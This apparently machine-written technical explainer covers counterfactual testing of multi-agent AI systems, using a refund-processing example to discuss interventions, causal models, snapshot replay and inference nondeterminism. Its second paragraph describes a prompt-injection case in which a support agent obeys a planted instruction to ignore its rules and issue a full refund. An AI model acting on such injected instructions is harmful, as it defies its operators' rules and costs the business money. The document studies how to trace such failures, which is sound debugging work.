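# Counterfactual testing of multi-agent AI systems: finding which inputs and messages drive behaviour

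## What a counterfactual test of a multi-agent system is

Counterfactual testing finds which inputs and messages drive the behaviour of a group of AI agents. A tester restarts a recorded run partway through with one item changed, then compares what follows with what happens when that item is unchanged. If changing one agent's message leads to a different result over repeated reruns, that message made a difference at that point. *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (2026) traces the idea to the method of difference, John Stuart Mill's nineteenth-century rule for finding a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one circumstance.

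Testers need such a method because a record of what happened doesn't reliably show why it happened. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call does the damage, but the agent made the decision one step earlier. Language models asked to read such transcripts and identify the step that caused the failure are mostly wrong, with about 14% accuracy at best on the benchmark Shah cites. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that an agent's own explanation can also mislead, because its written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action.

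Adding agents makes the problem worse. Reid and colleagues note that a language-model agent typically accepts another agent's flawed input as sound and builds on it, so a small early error can grow as it passes down a chain.

### Agents, messages and traces

An AI agent is an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often towards a set goal. Most agents relevant here consist of a large language model and the software around it. The software turns the model's text into actions, feeds the results back, and gives the model access to tools and some form of memory. A multi-agent system consists of several such agents that exchange information while they work on a task. One agent may assign sub-tasks to specialists and assemble their answers, or a group of equals may discuss a problem. Agents from different departments may also each do their own job and write to one another when their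 work overlaps.

A message is anything one agent produces that another agent receives. It is usually text, though some systems pass internal model states (the numbers inside the network) between models. The agent boundary is the point where one agent's output enters another agent's input. A tester who intervenes there can change what the receiver gets without changing the sender, whereas editing the sender's instructions would change the sender too.

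The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, actions and tool results in one run. Good records also include the timing and recipients of each message, what each agent wrote to memory, and the state of the environment. Shah's formal definition of a trace ends with a score between 0 and 1 for the outcome. A test needs a score of this kind because almost any two runs differ in some way.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a run, with everything before it left as it was. The unchanged part before the intervention is the frozen prefix, and the part after it, which has to run again, is the continuation. As *CausalFlow* (2026) points out, each step in a trace depends on the steps before it. If a tester pastes a new message into an old transcript and keeps the later steps unchanged, the result is a record of a run that could never have taken place.

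### A refund that goes wrong

Suppose a shop handles refunds with three agents. The returns agent checks whether the item has come back to the warehouse. The policy agent checks whether the customer bought it recently enough. They work separately, and each sends a report to the payment agent, which issues the refund only if both reports support it.

A customer now asks for a refund on an item that never came back and is also too old to return. The returns agent wrongly reports that the item is in the warehouse, the policy agent wrongly reports that the date is fine, and the payment agent issues the refund. A correct report from either of the first two agents would have stopped the payment.

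Suppose there are 1,000 undeserving claims of this kind. Both reporting agents read the customer's receipt, and 100 of the receipts are forgeries that always mislead both agents. On the other 900 claims, each agent independently makes a mistake one time in ten. We can then ask three questions about the returns report, each with a different answer.

*What tends to accompany a wrong refund?* The shop can answer this from its logs. The returns report is wrong in 190 runs, of which 100 involve forged receipts and 90 are ordinary slips. A wrong refund follows in 109 of those runs (57%), which include all the forgeries and the nine slips where the policy agent also slipped. The 57% is correct, but it is easy to misread as the effect of the returns report alone, when the forged receipts also contributed through the policy agent.

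To measure the average effect of changing the returns report, the tester has to intervene. They rerun all 1,000 claims, giving the payment agent a wrong returns report each time and leaving the policy agent alone. The refund is now wrong whenever the policy report is also wrong, which happens in 190 claims, or 19%. When the payment agent gets a correct returns report instead, the refund is never wrong. The average effect is therefore 19 percentage points, about a third of the estimate from the logs.

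*What would have happened in this very run?* Both reports were wrong. If the returns report is replaced with a correct one and the policy report is left as it was, the payment agent refuses, so the outcome of this run depended on the returns report. It also depended on the policy report, which makes it hard to divide the blame between them. In a run where the policy agent had got the date right, the same change to the returns report would have made no difference.

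The average across runs is useful to a manager deciding which agent to improve, but it can seriously mislead someone investigating one complaint, who needs the result for that run.

### Structural causal models

The standard notation for these distinctions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a list of equations, one for each variable, that give the value of the variable in terms of its direct causes and some background noise. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) puts it in one line:

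$$V_j = f_j(\mathrm{Pa}_j, U_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{Pa}_j$ (the "parents") stands for the variables that $V_j$ directly depends on, and $U_j$ stands for everything else that affects it, including chance. In the refund example, let $R$ be 1 if the receipt is a forgery, $A$ be 1 if the returns report is wrong, $B$ be 1 if the policy report is wrong, and $W$ be 1 if the refund is wrong. Then $A$ depends on $R$ and noise, $B$ depends on $R$ and separate noise, and $W = A \times B$. No variable may depend on itself, either directly or through other variables. Agents that answer each other back and forth satisfy this rule as long as each message at each moment counts as a separate variable.

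An intervention strikes out one equation and writes a chosen value in its place:

$$do(A = a'): \quad A = f_A(\mathrm{Pa}_A, U_A) \;\text{ becomes }\; A = a'$$

Every other equation stays the same. This is why the tester in the example got 19% and not 57%. Once they write the returns report themselves, it is no longer evidence of whether the receipt was forged.

Answering the question about one particular run takes an extra step. The usual procedure, set out in the machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), is to adjust the noise to fit what actually happened (abduction), replace the equation (action), and compute the result with the adjusted noise (prediction). The three refund questions use different parts of this procedure. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains, leaving out the action gives associations, leaving out the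 abduction gives average effects, and keeping both answers questions about the individual case. According to the textbook, the answer depends strongly on exactly how the noise enters the model.

Abduction is the hard part in medicine because nobody can look up a patient's unobserved traits. It is much easier for testers of AI agents. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) observe in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they can skip abduction because they know every input to their agents, including the receiving agent's internal memory, and can store the values at every step. If the record omitted that memory, the comparison would no longer concern the same situation.

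With language models, the tester can store everything up to the intervention, but the agents usually draw fresh random numbers afterwards. *Project Ariadne* (2026), for example, changes single steps in an agent's reasoning and resamples all later steps. The result falls between an individual effect and an average one, because it holds this run's history fixed up to the intervention and averages over chance afterwards.

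### Total and direct effects

A change can reach the outcome by more than one route. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease or alter how well the drug works. Someone who wants to know what the drug does for patients as they actually behave needs the total effect, the change in the outcome when everything after the intervention is free to respond:

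$$TE = E[Y_x] - E[Y_{x^*}]$$

where $Y_x$ is the value the outcome takes when the tester sets $X$ to $x$, and $x^*$ is the value used for comparison. Someone deciding whether to recommend aspirin alongside the drug needs the direct effect, with the other route held at a fixed value $z$:

$$DE_z = E[Y_{xz} - Y_{x^*z}]$$

In the refund example, the receipt can affect the payment by two routes, one through each report. If a tester swaps a genuine receipt for a forged one and lets both agents respond, the rate of wrong refunds rises from 1% (two independent errors) to 100%, a total effect of 99 percentage points. Holding the policy report fixed leaves only the route through the returns agent open. If the tester holds the policy report at "too old to return", which is correct, the forgery has no effect. If they hold it at the wrong value, the forgery raises the rate from 10% to 100%, an effect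 of 90 points.

So the direct effect is zero or 90, depending on the value at which the tester holds the other report. In a similar example from Pearl, a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug does nothing if the experimenter holds aspirin at its untreated level of none, but it works if the experimenter holds aspirin at some positive dose. Pearl calls the effect measured at the untreated level the natural direct effect, and the effect measured at a level the experimenter chooses the controlled direct effect. When causes work jointly, reporting a direct effect without the value of $z$ is close to meaningless.

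Most tests of language-model agents measure total effects because rerunning everything after the change is straightforward. Shah notes that to isolate the direct effect of a step, one would want the same random numbers in both versions of the run, and that is hard to arrange once the two versions contain different text.

### Where the measures come from

Testing messages by changing them is older than language-model agents. It grew up in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several agents learn by trial and error from rewards, usually in simple games. Jaques and colleagues wanted their agents to cooperate, and tried paying each agent a bonus for influencing the others. At each step the program works out how likely the other agent $j$ is to take each of its possible actions, given what agent $k$ really did. It then works out the same probabilities averaged over the things $k$ might have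 done instead. The influence of $k$ is the distance between the two:

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\big]$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are identical. $s_t^j$ is what agent $j$ can observe. For messages, the formula is the same except that the message agent $k$ sent one step earlier replaces its action.

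A small calculation shows how it behaves. Let the policy report support the claim, and let the payment agent be a little unreliable: it pays 90% of the time if the returns report says "returned" and 10% of the time if it says "not returned". Suppose the returns agent was equally likely to send either. Averaged over both messages, the payment agent pays 50% of the time. The influence of the message "returned" is then

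$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368$$

If the policy report had gone against the claim, the payment agent would have refused it no matter what the returns agent said, so the two distributions would have been the same and the influence zero.

Suppose only the sender changes, so that the returns agent says "returned" 90% of the time in this situation. The average probability of payment rises to 0.82, and the influence of the same message drops to 0.025, about a fifteenth of what it was, even though the payment agent reacts exactly as before. The score falls because most of the average now comes from the message under test. That may be fine for a training bonus, but it would mislead a tester, because an agent that makes the same mistake every time would seem to have hardly any influence.

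Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, use a measure without this property. Their message effect has the same form, but it draws the alternative messages uniformly, regardless of how likely the sender is to send each one, and would give 0.368 in both cases above. It also counts the receiver's next message along with its next choice, so it registers an effect even when a message only prompts a question in return. In their game, one agent holds a fruit and the other holds two tools, and they talk until one of them picks a tool for the fruit. Agents without memory picked the better tool in 84.8% of games with communication blocked and in 96.9% with it allowed. The effect of the fruit holder's messages on the tool holder was 0.133 with the channel blocked and 5.0 with it open.

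Agents can also appear to communicate when they do not. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does, from positive listening, where a message changes how the receiver behaves. They trained pairs of agents on small games in which each could send a symbol before acting. The symbols predicted the sender's next action, so a reader of the logs would have thought the agents were announcing their moves. They then trained agents with each of the sender's messages replaced by a random symbol before delivery, so the receiver could not use them. In the smallest games, the statistical link between message and action was 0.198, against 0.202 with normal delivery.

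The link turned out to be a by-product of the network's design. The same layers fed both the action and the message, and when Lowe and colleagues gave each its own network the link fell to 0.028. Their direct test of listening, which changes the message and looks at the receiver's action, found almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games. (The scale of that test needs care. Its lowest possible value there is 1.386, the natural logarithm of the four available symbols, so a positive score by itself is no evidence of listening.)

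In the refund system, the returns report could match the warehouse records perfectly while the payment agent decides on the policy report alone. The logs would contain accurate reports followed by sensible decisions, and only changing the returns report would reveal that the payment agent wasn't using it. Definitions of listening vary a little. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of the field, also counts an agent as listening when it processes a message and then rejects it, which a test that measures only actions will miss.

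A message can change what the receiving agent does without changing the system's result. In *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020) object to the measure used by Jaques and colleagues because a change in the receiver's actions does not necessarily mean better communication. They score messages by expected reward instead. Someone investigating a wrong refund needs to know whether a message changed the payment. A report might change the payment agent's wording, speed or next question but leave the payment the same.

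### What language-model agents change

The agents in the experiments above chose from four to ten symbols, so a program could try every alternative and compute the average exactly. A report in English has too many alternatives to list. Lowe and colleagues suggested sampling a few messages from the sender when there are too many to try. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, describes C3, which applies this idea to language models. C3 fixes the history, samples other messages that one agent might have sent, and follows each to its outcome. The tester must still decide what counts as a sensible alternative. Replacing "the item is in the warehouse" with its denial, with a blank, or with a report on some other order gives three different tests.

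Chance is also harder to remove. Language models choose their words by random sampling, so the same agent in the same situation may act differently the next time. Setting the sampling temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero does not fully solve the problem. According to Shah, models that run on a provider's servers still vary because of rounding in the arithmetic and the way the servers group requests, and some current models may not accept a temperature setting at all. If the payment agent paid in the original run and refuses after the tester corrects a report, it might also have refused in a rerun with the report unchanged. One rerun is therefore weak evidence, and the tester has to compare a set of continuations with the original report to a set with the corrected one.

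Tools with real side effects make restarting a run risky. Restarting a game only takes computing time, but a payment agent with access to a real bank account would send real money in every continuation in which it decides to pay. Shah leaves such tools out of scope and works with simulated ones. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the state of the environment by repeating all the recorded actions from the beginning, and checks that every observation matches the original byte for byte before it changes anything. This works because its environment is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. Replay would not work with a real bank, or with a customer who has already replied to a confirmation email, because neither is deterministic.

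## Saving a run so that it can be restarted from the middle

To test the returns report in the refund example, the tester has to restore the whole system to the moment just before the payment agent reads it. A transcript alone isn't enough, because it leaves out things that affect what happens next, such as a message waiting in a queue or how many random numbers the software has already drawn.

### What to save

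Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the state of a single agent at round $r$ as

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathsf{Tools}_r, E_r)$$

A snapshot of an agent needs to include the user's goal, the conversation so far, the agent's memory and any documents it has retrieved, the tools it can use, and the environment, including files, databases and the clock. A multi-agent system needs one such record for each agent, plus every message that one agent has sent and another hasn't yet read. If the policy report is still in the queue when the tester saves the run, and the snapshot omits the queue, the restored payment agent may wait forever or decide without the report. The snapshot also needs to preserve the order of messages, because a language model reads them as one sequence of text and may answer differently if two reports swap places.

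The table adapts Hydari and Iqbal's list of the places where variation enters an agent's run.

| Part of the run | What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model input | The exact text each model received, with hidden instructions and tool definitions | The software may assemble a different prompt |
| Memory and retrieved documents | Their contents at the restart point | An agent may know things it learned only later |
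| Pending messages | Sender, recipient, content and order | An agent misses a report or reads it at the wrong time |
| Environment | Files, databases and the clock | The same tool call returns a different answer |
| Tool results | Every call with its answer | The tester can't compare the restored run with the original |
| Random number streams | The current position as well as the seed | The restored run gets different draws |
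| Software | Model version, sampling settings, parsing and retry rules | The same model output leads to a different action |

A provider's own copy of a conversation is a poor substitute for a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a conversation it stores for a developer expires five minutes after the last request. Editing an old transcript can also remove reasoning that the agent had in the original run. Some models return blocks of reasoning for the developer to send back with later requests, and Anthropic's system rejects or drops those blocks if an earlier message has changed.

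The restart point should come before the item under test has affected anything. Suppose the tester restarts the refund run after the payment and edits the transcript so that the returns report is correct. The money has already gone, so the agent now has a history that called for refusing the refund but a ledger that shows it was paid. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that such a test measures only the direct effect of changing what the agent reads while the world stays the same. To measure the total effect, the tester has to restart before the error or correct the world along with the history.

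### Why the same request can get a different answer

Even a perfect snapshot will not reproduce a run if the model answers the same request differently. Hosted models can do this even at a temperature of zero, when a model always picks the highest-scoring token (a word or piece of a word). The differences start with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 rounds to 1230, and adding another 4 still gives 1230. Adding the two 4s first gives 1238, which rounds to 1240.

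*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that the order varies mainly because the batch of requests varies. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers for each one. The same batch gives the same result every time, but a user's answer can depend on how busy the server is. A common explanation is that parallel processors finish at unpredictable times, but the paper argues that this is not the main cause.

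Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used code that adds numbers in the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

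A changed token matters little when it only alters the name of a birthplace, but an agent may put it into a tool call, and the result of that call affects everything after it. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measures how often runs diverge because of a second source of variation, the prefix cache. An agent usually sends its whole growing transcript with every request, so servers store their calculations for the part already processed and reuse them. The experiment ran 80 tool-use tasks at temperature zero, one request at a time so that other users' requests could not affect the results. Every repeat matched the first run exactly with the cache off, but between 36% and 91% of the tasks took a different course from the uncached run when it was on, depending on the model and its settings. For one model, the share was 37.4% with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with weights compressed to four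 bits.

The cached runs were also deterministic. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state, the cached and uncached versions each repeated exactly, though they still differed from each other. The state of a run therefore includes what the server handled earlier, even though no request contains that history.

If a tester edits a message halfway through a transcript, the server can no longer reuse its cached calculations for the text after the edit. The edited run is then calculated differently from the unedited one, so some of the difference between them may come from the cache. If the tester controls the server, the simplest remedy is to turn prefix reuse off for both runs. Averages may be less affected than single runs. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, caching changed some answers to a set of school mathematics problems from right to wrong and others from wrong to right,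 with no detectable change in overall accuracy.

Removing the variation slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab's deterministic version took 42 seconds to answer 1,000 requests that the standard software answered in 26. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later cut the slowdown to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that on a shared server, a single request for deterministic output can slow a whole batch by 56%. It proposes generating text at full speed, checking it, and redoing any part that fails the check, so that only the requests that need determinism are slowed. *CoRun* (2026) instead keeps the fast code and pads batches to controlled sizes, and reports 15% to 324% more output per second than with batch-invariant code. Fixing the arithmetic alone doesn't guarantee repeatable answers, because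 the scheduler and the cache must also supply the same input each time, as *Vosti* (2026) explains.

Testers who use a provider's servers can rarely control any of this. Microsoft's *reproducible output* guide for hosted OpenAI models describes a seed, which works on a best-effort basis, and a "system fingerprint" that identifies the server's configuration. The fingerprint is worth recording because a change between the original run and the restart may mean that the tester is comparing two different systems.

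Pakhomov and Nijkamp set a seed on one hosted model at a temperature of 1 and compared four pairs of identical calls. None reproduced the original answer, but four pairs is a small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls reproduced the original answer. Shah also found that a local model with a fixed seed replays exactly if it handles one request at a time.

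### Exact and distributional replay

How closely a restored run must match the original depends on the question being tested. Pakhomov and Nijkamp distinguish two standards. Exact replay requires a restored run with nothing changed to match the original bit for bit when given the same random draws. Distributional replay allows individual continuations to differ, but each outcome must be as likely as it would be from the original state.

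To answer a question about one particular refund, the tester needs exact replay, because otherwise they can't separate the effect of the report from the effect of a different random draw. Distributional replay is enough for questions about averages, if the tester runs repeated continuations and compares them with a rerun control.

In either case the tester should measure how well the restoration works. A replay certificate is the measured rate at which a restored run agrees with the original when nothing has changed. For exact replay, the tester restores the run at several points and counts how often the continuation is the same. For distributional replay, they compare how often a chosen outcome occurs in restored runs and in reference runs, and decide in advance how large a gap they will accept. The original run supplies only one continuation, so they need more reference runs, which they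 can produce by repeating the recorded actions from the start. They also need to confirm that the check would catch a real difference.

If the changed and unchanged versions both start from the same restored snapshot, the comparison between them is sound even when the snapshot is slightly wrong, but it may apply to a different run from the original. Only a check against the original run connects the result to the refund the customer complained about. Pakhomov and Nijkamp looked at several methods that restart agents partway through and found none that reported a measured certificate. Shah's method includes a rate of matching actions, but his paper gives no figure for it.

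### Identical snapshots, different continuations

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also ran an experiment that shows why the measurement is necessary. They took 24 states from AgentCE-Bench, a simulated environment for tool-using agents in which tool calls can fail at random. They saved each state, restored it, and compared what followed with the live run. They checked that the copies were identical by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. A fixed script containing the correct answers, rather than a language model, chose every action, so any difference had to come from the environment.

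The environment uses the next number from a pseudorandom stream to decide whether a tool call fails. The same seed always produces the same sequence of numbers, and the experimenters gave each restored process the same seed as the live run. But the live run had already used part of the sequence when they saved it, and the restored process started again from the first number. A tool call that succeeded in the live run could therefore fail in the restored one.

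| Comparison with the live run | States that diverged, 5% tool failures | States that diverged, 20% tool failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh run with the same seed | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by repeating the recorded actions | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the same seed | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Snapshot restored with the stream's position | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Those rates of divergence are close to what two unrelated random sequences would produce (45% and 84%), so restoring the seed had almost no effect. Repeating the recorded actions worked because it used up the same random numbers. Saving the position of the random number stream and restoring it before each continuation fixed the problem.

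The fault was easy to miss. When the experimenters restored five copies of each snapshot, the copies agreed with one another in all 24 states because all five started from the same wrong position. A tester who compared only restored copies would have concluded that replay was perfect. The hashes didn't reveal the fault either, because a hash can't reflect something the snapshot never contained, although in a separate check they had detected all 45 small changes that the experimenters made to saved states.

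The final grades also hid the fault, because the script retried failed calls up to ten times for each item, and the live and restored runs always received the same grade. A language model might react to an error message by trying another tool or giving up, which could change the result, but the experiment didn't measure that. The 24 states weren't a random sample, so the rates of 9 and 20 are weak evidence of how often other systems would diverge. Although the repair removed every difference for this script, a snapshot could still omit something that another agent would use.

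A second environment, AppWorld, had a different fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp copied its database files back into place, but the software kept using the databases it already held in memory and gave no error. They noticed only because they compared the databases' contents after restoring them.

When agents run at the same time and share one random stream, which agent gets which number depends on their timing. If an edited message leads the returns agent to make one extra tool call, every later draw shifts, including those of the other agents. Giving each agent its own stream and saving each stream's position avoids this.

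### Reusing the same random draws

A tester who controls the model can go further and ask what this run would have produced with a different message but the same luck. For language models, the usual method treats the choice of each token as a contest. The model gives token $v$ a probability $P_{i,v}$ at position $i$, the software adds a random number $U_{i,v}$ from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the highest total wins:

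$$X_i = \arg\max_v \{\log P_{i,v} + U_{i,v}\}$$

This picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. To compute the counterfactual, the tester changes the message, runs the model to get new probabilities, and adds the original random numbers.

Suppose the payment agent pays 50% of the time after the original report and 40% of the time after a reworded one, and that in this run it paid. If we rerun it with the reworded report and fresh random draws, it pays in 40% of the reruns, so the new wording seems to have had a good chance of reversing the decision. If we reuse the original draws instead, the agent still pays in 80% of the runs that had ended in payment. The draws in those runs tended to favour payment, and only a fifth were close enough to refusal for the new wording to change the result. Runs that ended in refusal would still end in refusal, so the overall payment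 rate is half of 80%, or 40%, which matches the fresh reruns.

If nobody saved the random draws, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to reconstruct plausible ones from the text. At each position, the algorithm samples the highest total for the token that appeared, then lower totals for all the others. Many sets of draws fit the same text, so the method produces a range of possible continuations. It also needs the model's scores for every token, which providers do not usually supply.

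Once the two texts diverge, the shared random draws behave much like fresh ones, because each random number is tied to a position in the text. If the new reply opens with an extra phrase, the number that favoured "approve" as the fifth word now affects the fifth word of a different sentence.

The same token can also mean different things in different situations. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, the agent meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face it. Reusing the original random draws makes the agent more likely to pick option 2 again, so its caution with the bear is treated as evidence that it would be reckless with the lion.

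Pona and colleagues propose carrying over the action's meaning instead of its tokens. They label the original action with a category, here "cautious", and infer the random factors behind that category. They apply those factors to the new situation to predict its category, then choose among the actions that fit, in proportion to how likely the model was to take each one. Suppose the model would face the lion 60% of the time, take one cautious option 30% of the time, and take another 10% of the time. If the predicted category is "cautious", the two cautious options get probabilities of 75% and 25%.

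The method needs only samples from the model, so it works with hosted models. In tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments, it preserved the original meaning better than reusing token-level draws did. Because the method is designed to preserve meaning, this is stronger evidence of consistency than of accuracy. The answer also depends on the categories the tester chooses. For the refund system, "pays", "refuses" and "asks for more information" would be a reasonable set, but a tester who used only "pays" and "does not pay" would miss a change from refusing to asking.

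### Tools that act on the real world

Restoring a saved run does not make it safe to rerun a payment. Testers usually replace the real tool with a mock, which accepts the same calls but has no outside effect. For the refund system, a small program that keeps a pretend ledger can stand in for the bank. The program has to update the ledger after each payment, because the agent may check the balance. The snapshot has to include the ledger too.

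Playing back recorded tool results is simpler, but it works only while the agent makes the same calls as before. If a corrected returns report leads the payment agent to ask the warehouse for a photograph, the recording contains no response to that request. Continuations can quickly diverge from the recording even without any changes to the inputs. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-executed tasks with a hosted model, 52 of 56 model calls no longer matched the original sequence.

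Some environments are too complex for a simple stand-in. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) considers an operator who tells an agent in plain language how to configure a mobile phone network, sees the result, and wonders what a different instruction would have produced. The paper's method estimates the answer without using the real network again. It keeps the random draws behind the agent's original output and replaces the mobile network with a simulator, or "digital twin". Nobody recorded the mobile network's random conditions, such as changes in traffic, so a neural network infers conditions that would explain the original measurements. The agent then gets the new instruction with the same random draws as before, the simulator applies the resulting configuration under the inferred conditions, and the agent writes a new report.

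In 100 test cases, the method's average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15. Running the new instruction on the network itself gave an error of 0.28, because the fresh run had different conditions. Running it in the simulator with randomly chosen conditions gave 0.33. The same ranking held for delays (0.35, 0.52 and 0.60). The method can also produce enough candidate reports to make it very likely that at least one is close to the truth.

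These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The "real" network was a simulation, and the digital twin was a simplified version of it built with the same software and layout. The test also involved only one agent. A simulator of a shop's customers would have to predict how people would reply to emails they never received, and its errors would be much harder to measure.

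## Altering inputs and messages, and choosing what to compare them with

Before restarting the refund run, the tester has to decide what to change. They could withhold the incorrect returns report, blank it out, correct it or put another agent's name on it. Each change gives a number that could be called "the effect of the returns report", and these numbers can be very different. Each change also needs to be compared with a rerun control, in which the run restarts from the same point with nothing changed, because some continuations will differ by chance.

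### Changing the user's input

The simplest change is to reword the customer's request without changing its meaning. If the decision changes more often than it does in the rerun control, the decision depends on wording that shouldn't matter. Trying several wordings is better than trying one. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) looked for settled preferences, such as between indie games and blockbusters, by asking each question in seven wordings and keeping only the questions on which the model always picked the same option. A tester can filter refund claims in the same way before altering anything else, but the results will then apply only to claims that the agents decide consistently.

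Changing a fact, such as the purchase date on the receipt, tests whether the decision depends on that fact. The change may also alter which decision is right, so the tester has to update the scoring. Both reporting agents read the receipt, so the tester has to restart the run from a point before either of them reads it. If the tester changed the date only in the payment agent's copy, the policy report would still be based on the old date.

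### Withholding a message or sending a placebo

A tester can withhold a message from its receiver (hidden delivery) or replace it with a neutral text of the same format and similar length (a placebo message). *SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) compares both with real delivery, starting all three from the same frozen prefix.

Suppose the policy report wrongly supports the claim, and the tester runs 100 continuations for each version of the returns report:

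| What the payment agent receives from the returns agent | Refunds paid in 100 continuations |
|---|---|
| The original report: "The item is in the warehouse" | 90 |
| A placebo: "This is the returns desk's report on the claim" | 30 |
| Nothing | 10 |
| A corrected report: "The item is not in the warehouse" | 2 |

The rate with the real report is 80 percentage points higher than with the report hidden, and 60 points higher than with a placebo report. The 20-point difference is the effect of receiving any report, regardless of its content. In this example, the payment agent sometimes takes the arrival of a report as a sign that somebody has checked the return.

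Hiding the report can also produce a smaller difference than replacing it with a placebo. If the payment agent's instructions tell it to treat a missing report as "no objection", it might pay 70 times out of 100 when it receives nothing. Real minus hidden then drops to 20 points, while real minus placebo stays at 60. The comparison with hidden delivery shows what would happen if the returns agent stopped sending reports, while the comparison with the placebo is better for testing whether the report's content mattered. To find out what an accurate report would have done, the tester has to send one, which gives a difference of 88 points here.

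Withholding a message can also make a system look safer because the system stops doing its job. If a payment agent refuses every claim that lacks a returns report, withholding the reports prevents wrong refunds but also denies refunds to customers who deserve them. Zhu scores harmful actions and completed tasks separately for this reason, and a tester of the refund system should include some valid claims.

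A placebo should look like a routine report and contain nothing that bears on the decision. This is hard to write, because a report with no findings is itself a little odd. "No information about this return is available" isn't neutral, because it suggests that the check failed. "The check is complete" is worse, since it may encourage payment. In practice, the tester can write several placebos and check whether they give similar results. Zhu tried different neutral vocabularies and got the same average effect with each. If the payment rate varies a lot between placebos, the tester should report the range.

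### Changing what a message says

The tester can also deliver a real report from a different refund case. It has the returns agent's usual style and layout, so it avoids the oddness of a placebo, and it tests whether information about this particular case matters. If the tester leaves the other customer's order number in place, the test also shows whether the payment agent notices that the report is about the wrong order. If they change it to match the current case, the payment agent gets a believable report with different findings. The other case needs to be chosen carefully, because a report that also says "in the warehouse" will probably lead to the same decision and show nothing.

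Changing a single claim gives the most specific answer. For example, the tester replaces "in the warehouse" with "not in the warehouse" and changes as little else as possible. If the report also includes details that contradict the new claim, such as a worker scanning the item on Tuesday and putting it on shelf 14, the tester should change those too and describe the result as the effect of all the changes together.

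### Changing the sender or the timing

To find out whether the payment agent trusts some senders more than others, the tester changes only the sender's name on the report, for example from the returns agent to the customer. An average can hide the effect if the new name turns some refusals into payments and some payments into refusals, so it's worth counting how many individual decisions changed and comparing that count with the rerun control.

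Delaying a message tests whether its timing matters. If the returns report arrives after the policy report instead of before it, the payment agent reads the same information in a different order. Delivering the message after the decision checks the test itself. As Zhu points out, the receiver doesn't have the message when it decides, so the result should resemble hidden delivery. If the late report still seems to influence the payment, the information is probably reaching the payment agent another way.

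The tester can also replace the sending agent by restarting the run before the returns agent writes its report and giving that job to another model. This shows whether the other model would do the job better, but not why, because the new report may differ in facts, length and tone all at once. If every agent uses the same model, replacing it everywhere also changes how the payment agent reads reports. Zhu's experiment has this limitation, since each model received advice that the same model had written. A tester can separate the effect of changing the writer from the effect of changing the reader by saving reports from each model and giving every report to every receiving model.

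### Editing an agent's history

The payment agent's decision may depend on much more than the latest report, because the agent's history includes everything it has read and written. Pakhomov and Nijkamp name four ways of editing this history.

A *healed history* has its errors corrected. If the payment agent misread the shop's refund limit ten steps ago and has repeated the mistake since, the tester corrects every instance and continues the run. Comparing this run with one continued from the unedited history shows how much the old errors affect the agent now.

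A *provenance swap* keeps the content but changes its stated source, for example by presenting the agent's own earlier conclusion as another agent's.

A *placebo or length-matched synthetic history* replaces the real history with harmless or idealised text of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Liu and colleagues on agents playing a repeated game in which each could cooperate or not. After 80 rounds, one model cooperated 6.9% of the time. When the experimenters replaced all but two rounds with invented records of cooperation, the rate rose to 97.4%. The effect was smaller in weaker models.

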